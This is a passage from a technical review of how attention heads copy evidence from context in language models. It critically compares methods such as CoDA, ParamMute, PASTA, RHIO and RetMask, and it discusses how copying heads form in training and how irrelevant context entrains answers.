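Shi and colleagues tested CoDA mainly on CoFaithfulQA, a set of questions with passages that contain the answers. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark along with a method that silences feed-forward layers, which is the main method competing with CoDA. The score is context recall, which measures how far the answers agree with the passage, as a percentage.

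| Question set | Unmodified | ParamMute | Best other method | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.34 | 71.06 | 70.92 (fine-tuning) | 73.09 |
| NQ | 53.09 | 60.68 | 63.29 (DDR) | 63.09 |
| NewsQA | 60.27 | 65.24 | 65.12 (AARF) | 68.62 |
| SearchQA | 66.76 | 78.76 | 78.07 (DDR) | 80.92 |
| SQuAD | 77.93 | 80.58 | 81.57 (AARF) | 83.06 |
| TriviaQA | 61.80 | 60.89 | 63.62 (COIECD) | 63.10 |

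CoDA scores 72.0 on average, compared with 69.5 for ParamMute and 63.4 for the unmodified model. The paper claims the best score on all six sets, but in its table DDR scores higher on NQ and COIECD scores higher on TriviaQA. DDR trains the model to make better use of context, and COIECD is related to context-aware decoding. CoDA does not require training the model, so outscoring several trained models would be impressive.

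On RAGTruth, GPT-4o judged CoDA's answers more faithful than those of AARF, *ReDeEP*'s method for amplifying copying heads, for 57.5% of examples with Llama-3-8B, 56.1% with Llama-2-13B and 61.1% with Llama-2-7B. On Dolly, the paper reports win rates between 60% and 70%.

Some of these wins have little to do with faithfulness. An appendix describes five comparisons in detail, and in three of them the two answers contained the same facts. The evaluator preferred CoDA's answer because it added "Therefore, the answer is 1994", mentioned that it relied on the provided content, or put quotation marks around a name. In the fourth, AARF invented proportions for heart-disease risk factors and CoDA didn't, which is a real difference in faithfulness. In the fifth, AARF gave the better answer. Five chosen examples can't show how common such stylistic wins are, but they show that the judgements mix style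 with faithfulness.

CoDA also lost less context recall than AARF or the unmodified model when unrelated passages were added to the prompt. A chart shows this for all six question sets, but the text does not give the sizes of the drops. CoDA increased the time per answer by 15% to 17% on RAGTruth and Dolly. In a separate test with prompts of 100 to 2,600 tokens, the increase was 13% to 28%, calculated from the published times, and was smallest for the longest prompts.

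### Is the comparison with ParamMute fair?

CoDA's lead over ParamMute is reliable only if both methods answered the same questions. Nine of the methods in CoDA's table, including the unmodified model, have the same context recall to two decimal places as in ParamMute's table, so their figures were presumably taken from there.

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct each question five times without a passage and keeping the questions to which it gave the same answer at least three times. They split these by whether that answer agreed with the passage, and tested ParamMute only on those where it conflicted. For HotpotQA, that left 1,427 questions. CoDA's appendix instead lists 1,546 "faithful" samples, which is the number of HotpotQA questions where the model's answer agreed with the passage. The difference is much larger for TriviaQA, which has 767 conflicting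 questions and 5,887 agreeing ones.

The appendix probably lists the wrong counts. If CoDA had really been tested on questions where the model already knew the passage's answer, the test would have been much easier, and the model should have scored far above 63% on TriviaQA. CoDA's scores also vary across the six sets much as the other methods' do. But the two papers also define context recall differently. ParamMute compares the model's answer with the passage's answer, while CoDA measures the share of facts in a response that the passage supports.

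A difference of that kind could account for a lead of two or three points. Huang and colleagues examined 50 of ParamMute's wrong answers and found that 48% were partial matches, 20% were errors in the benchmark's labels, and only 22% came from the model answering from memory. So a method could gain a few points if its answers were worded more completely, without being more faithful.

### Gains without stronger copying

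ParamMute raises context recall without strengthening any attention head. It measures the fraction of neurons that are active in each feed-forward layer, picks the eight layers where this fraction increases most from the agreeing to the conflicting questions, and sets their output to zero. It then trains a small add-on to the model with 32,580 examples, rewarding answers that become much more likely when the passage is present. The next table shows averages over the six question sets. Memory recall measures how often the model gives its remembered answer, so lower is better.

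| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Context recall | Memory recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.37 | 10.89 |
| Eight feed-forward layers silenced, no training | 68.57 | 6.32 |
| Training only | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| Both (ParamMute) | 69.54 | 6.18 |
| Training, with attention silenced in the same eight layers | 68.35 | 6.81 |

Silencing alone produced more than five points of improvement, most of the total. A rise in context recall is therefore not evidence that a model copies more strongly, since weakening the remembered answer has nearly the same effect. *ReDeEP*'s contest account predicts this, and it also applies to CoDA's gains. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports something similar for a model trained to quote its context directly. The model's answers visibly copy more, but the paper attributes the improvement to lower confidence in parametric knowledge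 rather than to stronger representations of the context.

The last row of the table seems to conflict with the idea that copying falls short in the middle-to-late layers. ParamMute's eight layers are also middle-to-late, and the trained model still scored five points above the unmodified one with every attention head in those layers switched off. Training may have let heads in other layers take over, and CoDA may edit different layers, but the heads in those eight layers can't be essential for faithful answers.

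On grade-school maths problems without a document, ParamMute's accuracy was 9.9%, compared with 64.1% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Turning the silenced layers back on restored it to 63.7%, so a user could keep them on and silence them only for questions that come with documents. Shi and colleagues do not report testing CoDA on tasks without documents, where it would still rescale attention.

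ParamMute was also tested more broadly than CoDA, on nine Llama and Qwen models and a second benchmark, ConFiQA, whose passages contradict well-known facts. On ConFiQA, it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average context recall from 22.5% to 69.8%. CoDA has results only for Llama models and none on passages like ConFiQA's, which most closely resemble the conflict between Okafor and Lindgren.

### What rescaling can change

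Multiplying a head's attention to a token changes how much the head takes from that token. It doesn't change what the OV circuit writes about it. In terms of the direct contribution $\phi$ from earlier, if a head's inputs stay the same, then CoDA does this:

$$\phi'_{t,j} = w_j\,\phi_{t,j}$$

Rescaling makes each head do more of what it already does with the evidence, whether that helps or not. For the two heads in the Eiffel Tower example from Gema and colleagues, a weight of 1.48 raises the first head's attention to the phrase from 0.30 to 0.44, but its contribution to "Yuki" stays at practically zero. The second head's contribution rises from 1.3 to about 1.9. A suppression head that lowers the answer's logit by 1 would lower it by 1.48 with the same weight.

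The formula also implies that most of the direct gain should come from heads that already copy. A head that adds 2 to Okafor's logit adds another 0.96, and one that adds 0.02 adds about another 0.01. CoDA rescales attention in every head of the chosen layers, so it strengthens the existing copying heads along with the rest. AARF also strengthens copying heads, but CoDA's boost is smaller.

A head that could copy but normally attends elsewhere would be the best candidate to recruit. Suppose such a head puts 0.001 of its attention on "Okafor" and adds 0.01 to Okafor's logit. If it put 0.1 there, it would add 1. CoDA's weight cannot exceed $2-\alpha$, or 1.5 in this example, so it can raise the attention to at most 0.0015 and the contribution to at most 0.015. Stronger interventions can recruit such a head. Basu and colleagues, for example, multiplied the raw attention scores by 10 before the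 softmax, which can move nearly all of a head's attention to the chosen position.

Rescaling can still change a head's overall effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to Okafor's lead when it reads the evidence and subtracts 1.5 because of everything else it reads, for a net effect of −0.5. With weights of 1.48 and 0.52, the two parts become about +1.48 and −0.78, so the head now raises Okafor's lead by 0.7 instead of lowering it, even though its OV circuit is unchanged. This works only if the head already writes towards Okafor when it reads the evidence.

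CoDA can also act indirectly. The edited heads change the residual stream, so heads in later layers receive different inputs, and one that wrote nothing useful could start to write something useful. This may be how the effect Shi and colleagues propose happens, but they don't measure it. They report no copying score for any head before and after the intervention, and no version of CoDA that edits only copying heads or only non-copying ones. Their results would look the same if all the improvement came from heads that were already copying.

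### Are the anchors evidence?

CoDA assumes that the most-attended tokens represent the evidence well. But the published formula averages attention over every position in the text, and most positions have nothing to do with answering the question. Suppose that in a 1,000-token prompt, the heads at the last position put 30% of their attention on "Okafor", a large share. This adds only 0.0003 to Okafor's score, while the average token's score is 0.001, because all the scores add up to 1. Okafor can become an anchor only if many other positions attend to it too.

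The average is also biased towards early tokens, because a token can receive attention only from its own position and later ones. If every position spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the first token in this prompt would score about eleven times as high as one in the middle.

Tokens that receive a lot of attention from everywhere are often uninformative, and researchers call them attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a common way to find them by adding up the attention each token receives and looking for extreme values. CoDA ranks its anchors in essentially the same way. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Punctuation and words with little meaning can also be sinks. Heads often attend to such tokens when nothing else is relevant,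 because their attention weights must add up to one. Shi and colleagues restrict the anchors to context tokens, which may exclude the first token of the prompt but not the punctuation inside the document.

The comparison with the anchors may not pick out evidence either. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured the angles between value vectors. In Llama and Mistral models, the typical cosine between two ordinary tokens was about 0.1, so most value vectors are close to unrelated. The cosine between the first token and an ordinary one was about −0.1 to −0.2. Suppose that these cosines are exactly 0.1 and −0.15, that there are ten anchors, and that CoDA uses the same minimum and sharpness as before. The weights would be:

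| Token | Ten ordinary anchors | First token and nine ordinary anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token that is an anchor | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Any other ordinary token | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| First token | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Ordinary anchors get the highest weight because CoDA compares each of them with itself, which gives a cosine of 1. The first token gets the lowest because its value vector points away from the others. With ten ordinary anchors, every other word in the prompt gets nearly the same boost, relevant or not. The heads would take about 40% more from the whole text and less from the first token. Taking less from the first token would lose little, since Mudarisov and colleagues also found that its value vector is typically about 3 to 10 times shorter than the others.

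Real cosines vary from token to token, so the actual weights would be more spread out, and words related to the anchors would get more weight. If "Okafor" is an anchor, its other mentions would probably get more weight too. But the stretching in the third step assigns a 0 and a 1 in every head, however small the differences are, so CoDA can't leave a head's attention unchanged when the document contains no relevant evidence.

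Ye and colleagues included a control in their DySCO experiments that would help test whether the anchors matter. They sharpened every head's attention by the same factor, so that tokens with a lot of attention got more and the rest got less, without using any information about which text is relevant. On HotpotQA with 128,000 tokens of text, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 46% to 51%, almost as much as DySCO, which reached 52%. On a multiple-choice test, it lowered accuracy from 61% to 56%, while DySCO raised it slightly. Boosting whatever already gets attention can therefore help on at least some question-answering tasks, so without such a control it is hard to say whether CoDA's comparison of value vectors adds anything.

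### All heads or selected heads?

PASTA, an older method from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023), offers better evidence that some heads can carry more than they normally do. A user marks part of a prompt, and PASTA multiplies certain heads' attention to everything else by 0.01, then rescales the weights to add up to one. To choose the heads, Zhang, Singh and colleagues steered one head at a time on training examples and kept those that improved performance across several tasks. This tests what a head does when it is made to attend to the marked text, whereas most tests for copying heads look at what it attends to by default.

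Individual heads differed widely, even within one layer. When LLaMA-7B had to answer in JSON, a data format, steering the selected heads raised the share of valid outputs from 60% to 97%. Steering all heads gave worse results than not steering at all. The researchers suggest that steering every head amplified the marked text at the expense of other information the model needed. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads, out of 1,024 in this model.

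PASTA also worked when facts conflicted. The prompts stated an old fact and then a new one, and the user marked the new one. LLaMA-7B then assigned the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 98.8% of cases, up from 58.5% without PASTA, even with heads selected on other tasks. Nobody checked how many of these heads were already copying heads, so the result doesn't show that non-copying heads were responsible. PASTA also requires someone to mark the right text.

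PASTA's failure when applied to all heads doesn't mean that CoDA must fail too, because CoDA's effect is smaller. PASTA changes the balance between marked and unmarked text by a factor of 100, while CoDA, with the values used above, changes the balance between the most and least favoured tokens by a factor of about 3. Some more recent methods steer all heads, and others steer only some. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a fixed boost to the user's instructions in every head, and describes another method, SpotLight, that also steers all heads. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) steers only about a quarter of the heads in each chosen layer, to avoid disturbing the others. It picks the heads that already attend most to the relevant parts of the prompt, rather than recruiting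 new ones.

### Perhaps the heads were carrying evidence already

The best argument for CoDA is that many heads classed as non-copying already write useful information about the evidence, which tests for literal copying miss. LOCOS found heads that promote the right answer while attending to different words, and Lin and colleagues saw 238 heads in Llama-3.1-8B copy at some step. If useful contributions are that widespread, small increases in them could add up.

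Suppose CoDA edits eight layers with 32 heads each. Twenty copying heads each add 0.15 to Okafor's logit, and the other 236 add 0.01 each. A weight of 1.48 increases the copying heads' total contribution by 1.44 and the other heads' by 1.13. Nearly half of the direct improvement would then come from heads that no test had identified, although each has little effect.

This would make CoDA's results easier to explain, but it changes the claim. The heads would be passing on more of what they had always written rather than learning to copy, and many of them would have counted as copying heads from the start under the broad definition. Some evidence also counts against such a wide spread. When Gema and colleagues ablated the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B, the model's score fell to zero, so what the other 1,100 or so heads wrote was not enough to answer the questions.

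An experiment could settle much of this with existing tools. It would use questions like the museum one, with fluent passages that contradict what the model remembers, and proceed as follows:

1. Score every head in the edited layers with several tests, on separate data. Call a head non-copying only if it fails all of them.
2. Measure each head's contribution $\phi$ from the evidence, with and without CoDA.
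3. Apply CoDA to the copying heads only, to the non-copying heads only, and to random groups of heads. Adjust the strength so that each version changes the residual stream by the same amount.
4. Repeat this with the true evidence as anchors, with random anchors, and with plain sharpening in place of CoDA.
5. Run full CoDA again, but put back the non-copying heads' original outputs, and see whether the faithful answers disappear.

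Shi and colleagues would be right about the mechanism if editing only the non-copying heads produced much of the gain, if those heads' contributions grew, and if restoring their original outputs removed the gain. If editing only the copying heads worked as well as editing all of them, CoDA would be another way to strengthen known copying heads. If random anchors or plain sharpening worked as well as CoDA, the choice of evidence would not explain the improvement.

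The second step would also show which heads are worth directing to the evidence. Dividing $\phi$ by a head's attention to the evidence gives the head's contribution per unit of attention. In the Yuki example, this is about 0 for the first head and about 16 for the second, so only the second would be worth directing there.

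## Can training produce more or stronger copying heads?

Rescaling attention, as CoDA does, can't do much to improve a head whose output contains nothing useful about the evidence. Training can improve such a head because it changes the OV circuit as well as the QK circuit. Ordinary training already rewards copying. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context. It is less clear whether developers can train a model to copy more than it would learn to anyway.

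### How copying heads appear

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear abruptly during training, at the same time as a sharp drop in the loss (the model's average prediction error). They saw this in models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

Copying is hard to study in ordinary text because a model can predict "Susie" after "Granny" either by copying from the context or by recalling the pair. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a task that a model can solve only by copying. The context is a series of random vectors, and a final vector, the query, is correlated with one of them. The model has to find that vector and reproduce a transformed version of the one right after it. Every sequence uses new vectors, so the model can't recall the answer from training.

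Small transformers made no progress on this task for a while and then improved suddenly. When the loss dropped, one head began to attend to the previous position, and a head in a later layer began to attend to the answer. This happened in networks of 2 to 32 layers whenever they solved the task. The researchers then froze a trained network's internal layers and trained only new input and output layers on a standard set of handwritten characters. The network adapted quickly, which suggests that its heads had learned a general way to match and copy.

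Lavie and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the suddenness. It covers the previous-token head, which supplies the first half of the induction circuit. They analysed a single attention head that had to output the preceding token, and compared two patterns, one that spreads attention evenly and one that attends only to the previous token. Their theory gives each mixture of the two a cost, and a trained network should settle on the cheapest. In rough outline, the cost is

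$$C(a) \approx R(a) - P\,B(a)$$

where $a$ measures how far attention has moved towards the previous token, $R$ is the cost of the weights this requires, $P$ is the number of training sequences, and $B$ is the improvement in fit per sequence. $R$ rises steeply as soon as attention leaves the even pattern, so a half-formed copying pattern costs a lot and gains little. Suppose that full copying costs 50 more than even attention and gains 0.5 per sequence. Below 100 sequences even attention is cheaper, and above 100 full copying is.

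In the main example, the theory predicted a switch at about 300 sequences, and networks trained in the usual way also switched there. Longer sequences need more data. By the leading term of the published formula, going from 25 to 50 tokens roughly triples the amount needed. When the researchers removed the softmax from the attention layer, the copying pattern sharpened gradually, so the sudden switch depends on the softmax making attention weights compete. The theory only describes a single layer trained directly on copying, and its threshold is an amount of data, not a point in training.

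### Changing the training data

If copying depends on the data, a developer might get more of it by choosing the data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training example contributes to a particular induction head. With $\theta_h$ for the head's own weights, $L(z)$ for the loss on example $z$, and $f$ for a measure of how well the head does induction, the estimate is

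$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

where $H$ approximates the curvature of the loss. Leaving $H$ aside, an example gets a high score when the weight change that would reduce the loss on it would also make the head better at induction.

To test these estimates, the researchers retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the period when induction heads form. Repeating the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form sooner, and removing them delayed their formation. Repeating or removing the same number of random examples had little effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, database records, and a nonsense string that repeated "Aczg". Examples picked for one induction head also affected the others.

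But the heads ended up about equally strong in every version. They continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples during the critical period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training data as a whole produces these heads, and that the influential examples mainly affect how quickly the heads develop.

They also used a language model to describe the repetitive patterns and write programs that generate more text like them. Adding this synthetic text raised induction scores by 10% to 16%, for example from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest model. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model helped the largest model more than patterns found with the largest model itself. These scores are from the end of the period when the heads form, so the heads may only have formed sooner, and the gain may later disappear. The researchers didn't retrain any model with more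 than 160 million parameters. For now, their results give little reason to expect that more repetitive text would strengthen copying in a model that has already finished training.

### Copying comes before suppression

A model also has to learn when not to copy. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models throughout training on the name task described earlier. The right answer is "Mary", but early in training the models preferred the repeated name, "John". After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 32% of the time, although its predictions on ordinary text had kept improving. Nine other training runs of the same model also fell below chance.

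To find the cause, the researchers selected heads whose output made the models' answers worse (21 of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M). On separate prompts, they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences that didn't repeat a name. This raised Mary's logit relative to John's by 0.80 in Pythia-160M, 0.29 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.38 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

This shows that the heads favoured "John", but they could have raised its logit for some reason less specific than copying. To test this, the researchers replaced the heads' value vectors at the first "John" with vectors from a sentence that had the other name in that place. They left the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the second "John". In every model, the heads' contribution moved away from "John" and towards the substituted name, which shows that the heads were copying whichever name stood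 at the position they read.

At this stage, the head that later suppresses the repeated name did almost nothing. In Pythia-160M, it put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". That rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training. When the researchers transplanted this one head's final weights into the early model, accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. The same transplant raised accuracy to 89% and 81% in the two larger models. The transplants closed between 35% and 68% of the logit gap between the early and finished models, so other components had to develop as well.

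The experiment suggests that more copying is not an improvement in itself. Suppose the museum's press release thanks Lindgren twice and names Okafor once. A model that copies strongly but can't tell which name to copy might answer "Lindgren", and the error would come from the document rather than from memory. Dahiya and Blondin established the full account only for three sizes of Pythia. They found related reversals in GPT-2 and OLMo models but don't claim that the same mechanism causes them. They also can't yet explain why copying develops first.

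### Training against unfaithful answers

Once a model has copying heads, a developer can use them to make training data. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, introduced a method called RHIO, which masks a model's copying heads to make it write unfaithful answers and then trains the intact model to tell these from faithful ones. (This is a different team from the one that developed ParamMute.)

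A pilot study tested whether masking produces unfaithful answers. Llama-2 chat models wrote paragraph-length answers from supplied documents, and an automatic checker measured how many of their sentences the documents supported.

| Model | No heads masked | Top 100 copying heads masked | 100 other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1 | 35.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 80.1 | 41.1 | 75.1 |
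| Llama-2-70B | 86.4 | 51.5 | 88.2 |

Masking 2% of the largest model's 5,120 heads removed two-fifths of its score. Unlike most of the masking experiments described earlier, this one measured faithfulness directly, using long answers rather than short needles. The researchers also sorted the errors by hand and found a similar mix with and without masking. The most common error was an answer partly supported by the documents and partly invented.

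The training works as follows:

1. Mask the top 100 copying heads and have the model answer 5,677 questions from documents. These are the unfaithful answers. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, writes the faithful ones.
2. Train the intact model on both sets, with one special token that marks faithful answers and another that marks unfaithful ones.
3. When the model is in use, compute its logits with each token, and combine them as 1.2 times the faithful logits minus 0.2 times the unfaithful ones.

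The table gives average faithfulness scores on five sets of questions.

| Training and decoding | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on faithful answers only | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| Trained on both sets | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Trained on both sets, with the contrast in step 3 | 82.4 | 83.8 |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 82.3. The paper's headline gain of 12.84% for the smaller model is a relative figure, equal to 9.4 points. Most of that gain came from training rather than from the contrast. On one set of questions, the smaller model's answers covered 42% of the claims in the reference answers, down from 48% with training on faithful answers only. However, human raters judged the larger model's answers more complete than before.

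Huang and colleagues didn't measure any heads after training, so RHIO may have taught the model to avoid certain kinds of statement without changing how it copies. The same doubt applies to the model trained to quote its context in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*. The two sets of answers also came from different models, so the smaller model could have partly learned to tell the 70B model's writing from its own. That can't explain the whole gain, because training on answers from masked models helped more than training on unfaithful answers that the Llama-2 models were prompted to write.

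### Preferring the intact model's answers

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, avoid the problem of different authors by taking both answers from the same model. Their method, RetMask, has the model answer an ordinary chat request once intact and once with its copying heads zeroed. When asked to introduce a company called "Chengdu Push Biotechnology Co., Ltd", the masked model shortened the name to "Chengdu" and left words out of the address.

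The model then learns to prefer the intact answer through direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers. With $y^{+}$ for the intact model's answer, $y^{-}$ for the masked model's, $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for the original, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{+})}{\pi_0(y^{+})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{-})}{\pi_0(y^{-})}\right)$$

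Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as $y^{+}$ gains probability relative to $y^{-}$. When the researchers removed this contrast and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on its own intact answers, its score on long texts fell sharply.

They used about 294,000 requests, with an average length of only 64 tokens, and then tested the models on HELMET, the collection of long-context benchmarks mentioned earlier. As controls, they masked other heads instead, or took the rejected answers from a smaller model. These are the scores for inputs of 128,000 tokens:

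| Source of the rejected answers | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama, questions with retrieved documents | Llama, ranking passages | Qwen3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.40 | 58.58 | 13.73 | 44.73 |
| Smaller model | 47.53 | 60.83 | 13.44 | 45.51 |
| Non-copying heads masked | 47.19 | 59.00 | 11.38 | 45.48 |
| Random heads masked | 47.04 | 59.29 | 10.79 | 45.37 or 45.86 |
| Copying heads masked (RetMask) | 48.68 | 59.71 | 18.16 | 45.62 |

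RetMask raised Llama's average score by 2.28 points. The two masking controls reached an average of about 47.1, so about 0.7 points of the gain came from masking in general and about 1.6 depended on masking the copying heads. About two-thirds of that 1.6-point advantage came from a single task, ranking passages by relevance, where the controls made the model worse. Llama's score for citing its sources also rose from 3.09 to 5.25, although both scores are very low. On questions with retrieved documents, the most relevant category for faithfulness, RetMask gained only 1.1 points, and using a smaller model's answers as the rejected ones worked better.

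For Qwen3-8B, the choice of heads to mask made little difference at this length. The paper gives two figures for masking random heads, one below RetMask's score and one above it. At shorter lengths, RetMask did better than random masking, but its gains over the untrained model were at most 1.35 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. RetMask also modestly improved two Olmo-3 models.

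Ma and Okazaki suggest that the method works best when a few heads do most of the copying, as in Llama. When copying is spread more widely, the remaining heads can compensate for the masked ones, so the two answers differ less and the model learns less from them. This explanation fits what is known about backup heads. But only three of the four models have comparable retrieval scores, which is too few to establish the pattern.

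### Which heads changed?

Unlike RHIO's developers, Ma and Okazaki measured the heads again after training. In Llama, the average retrieval score rose from 0.017 to 0.020. The 40 heads they had masked to create the training data gained 0.051 on average, while the others gained 0.001. They conclude that RetMask selectively strengthens the masked heads.

Per head, the masked heads did gain about fifty times as much. But Llama-3.1-8B has 984 other heads, so the totals are closer than the averages suggest:

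$$40 \times 0.051 = 2.04 \qquad\qquad 984 \times 0.001 \approx 0.98$$

By this calculation, the other heads account for about 32% of the total increase. Because of rounding, their average gain could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, so their share could be between about 19% and 42%, which is a sizeable minority even at the low end.

The same average gain could come from nearly all the other heads improving very slightly, or from about 20 of them gaining 0.05 each while the rest stayed the same. Only the second case would look like recruitment. A count of the heads that rose above the usual threshold of 0.1 would help distinguish the two, but the paper doesn't report one.

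It is also uncertain whether the heads themselves became better at copying. A head's score counts only tokens that the model generates, so it depends on how much of the needle the model repeats. Suppose a head attends to the right token whenever the model quotes the needle. If the model quotes half of the needle before training and 60% afterwards, the head's score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the head works as before. The score of a head that attends to the right token for only one in fifty quoted tokens would rise from 0.01 to 0.012. More literal answers could therefore produce the pattern that Ma and Okazaki found, with large gains in the best copying heads and tiny ones elsewhere.

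Two further measurements would settle much of this. Measuring each head's direct contribution $\phi$ on the same fixed answer before and after training would remove the effect of more literal answers. The second measurement is the control models' retrieval scores. If training with random heads masked also raised the scores of the original 40 heads, masking those heads in particular would not explain their improvement.

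### A copying component outside the attention heads

Godey and Artzi gave their models a separate component for copying instead of trying to improve the attention heads. They call it a Copy-Paste head, but it isn't an attention head and doesn't write to the residual stream. It works at the output, where it assigns a weight $\beta_j$ to each position $j$ in the context and adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token. With $p_{\text{LM}}$ for the ordinary output and $x_j$ for the token at position $j$, the probability of token $v$ is

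$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda \sum_{j:\,x_j = v} \beta_j$$

The model learns for itself how large $\lambda$, the share given to copying, should be at each step.

Suppose that on the original museum prompt the ordinary output gives Lindgren a probability of 0.5 and Okafor 0.2, the copying component gives Okafor 0.7, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The combined probabilities are then 0.45 for Okafor and 0.25 for Lindgren. The component can't add to Lindgren's probability, because that name doesn't appear in the prompt. If the press release also mentioned Lindgren, the component could copy the wrong name as easily as a head can.

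Godey and Artzi trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the component. They counted induction heads by giving the models a random sequence that repeats once and looking for heads that put more than 0.3 of their attention on the token to be copied. On inputs of 128 tokens, including the repeat, models with the component had 4 such heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. They also predicted the repeated tokens better.

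On a needle test with texts of up to 64,000 tokens, the component raised the score of a model with full attention from 49.7 to 54.8. In a model whose attention heads could attend only to the last 256 tokens, the score rose from 14.3 to 99.4. Attention could not reach most of the needles in that model, so the component must have supplied the answer.

In another test, the researchers trained models to answer HotpotQA questions while the question and answer tokens could get information from the documents only through the copying component. Attention heads still processed each document and the question, but separately. With five irrelevant documents mixed in, these models kept 90% to 97% of the accuracy of models that could read the documents normally. A model therefore doesn't need its attention heads to carry the words of an answer from the document to the output if it has another route and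 has learned to use it.

The component also changes how the rest of the network learns. In an ordinary model, the output layer compresses an error signal for tens of thousands of tokens into a vector with perhaps 2,000 entries, and more than 99% of the signal's magnitude is lost. The copying component compares positions instead of vocabulary items, so more of the signal reaches the rest of the network. When Godey and Artzi blocked the component's signal from reaching the rest of the network, most of its benefit disappeared. Models that predict single bytes, and so have a vocabulary of only 257, didn't benefit from the component. These results suggest that it helps largely by training the network better, not only by supplying copied tokens.

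The count of four heads covers only literal copying of random tokens. Concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning, could be as common as before. The count also doesn't measure how much the models still rely on the remaining four.

The best evidence suggests that further training of a finished model mainly strengthens copying heads that already exist, though this evidence comes largely from the retrieval scores of one Llama model. Small gains elsewhere mean that training may also recruit some new heads, but no experiment has shown a head starting to carry the evidence after previously writing nothing useful about it. Many induction heads become unnecessary when a model has a separate copying component from the start, so the number of copying heads is a poor measure of how well a model copies.

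## When does copying from the context make answers worse?

Most tests of faithfulness use a document that contains the expected answer, so a model that copies more scores higher. In ordinary use, the document may be irrelevant or wrong, and then a model that copies more readily makes more mistakes. Copying can also cause a model to get stuck repeating its own output.

### Any word in the prompt becomes more likely

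Suppose the search software finds the wrong press release, and the prompt reads "The director of the Castle Museum is Haddad. The director of the Harbour Museum is". The prompt doesn't include the name of the Harbour Museum's director, but the press release makes the model more likely to answer "Haddad". Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. A token's logit rises because the token has already appeared in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant.

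They measured the effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, using factual questions with a short context in front. For a question about the colour of a mango's flesh, the contexts were these:

| Type of context | Example | Token measured |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
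| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

All four types of context made the measured token more likely. Such tokens usually start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could multiply that by 10 to 100. False statements had a larger effect than true ones. Ordinary induction can't explain the random case, because nothing in the question repeats a token that came before "Promotion".

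Irrelevant and random contexts slightly lowered the correct answer's logit in every model except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but a related context could help. For example, Llama-3.1-8B at first continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about the language of Russia made "Spanish" a top answer.

### Turning off the entrainment heads

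Niu and colleagues searched for the heads responsible by giving each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads an on-off switch and training the switches by gradient descent. Gradient descent can't adjust a true on-off switch, so they used a smooth approximation during training. The training rewarded raising the correct answer's score relative to the distracting token's and penalised turning off more heads than necessary. Because the search adjusts all the switches together, it can find heads that matter only in combination.

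For questions about capital cities, the search found 36 heads. These are the results on questions that the search hadn't used:

| Measure | No context | Distracting context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer's lead in logits, all heads on | 10.76 | 7.69 |
| Correct answer's lead in logits, 36 heads off | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Distracting token's average rank, all heads on | 1,757 | 38 |
| Distracting token's average rank, 36 heads off | 1,707 | 1,290 |

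The context raised the distracting city's logit by 4.24 with all heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. With those heads off, the context even increased the correct answer's lead, perhaps because it still indicated that the answer should be a capital. The correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 with or without the heads, so on this test entrainment pushed the model towards the distracting city but almost never made it the top answer.

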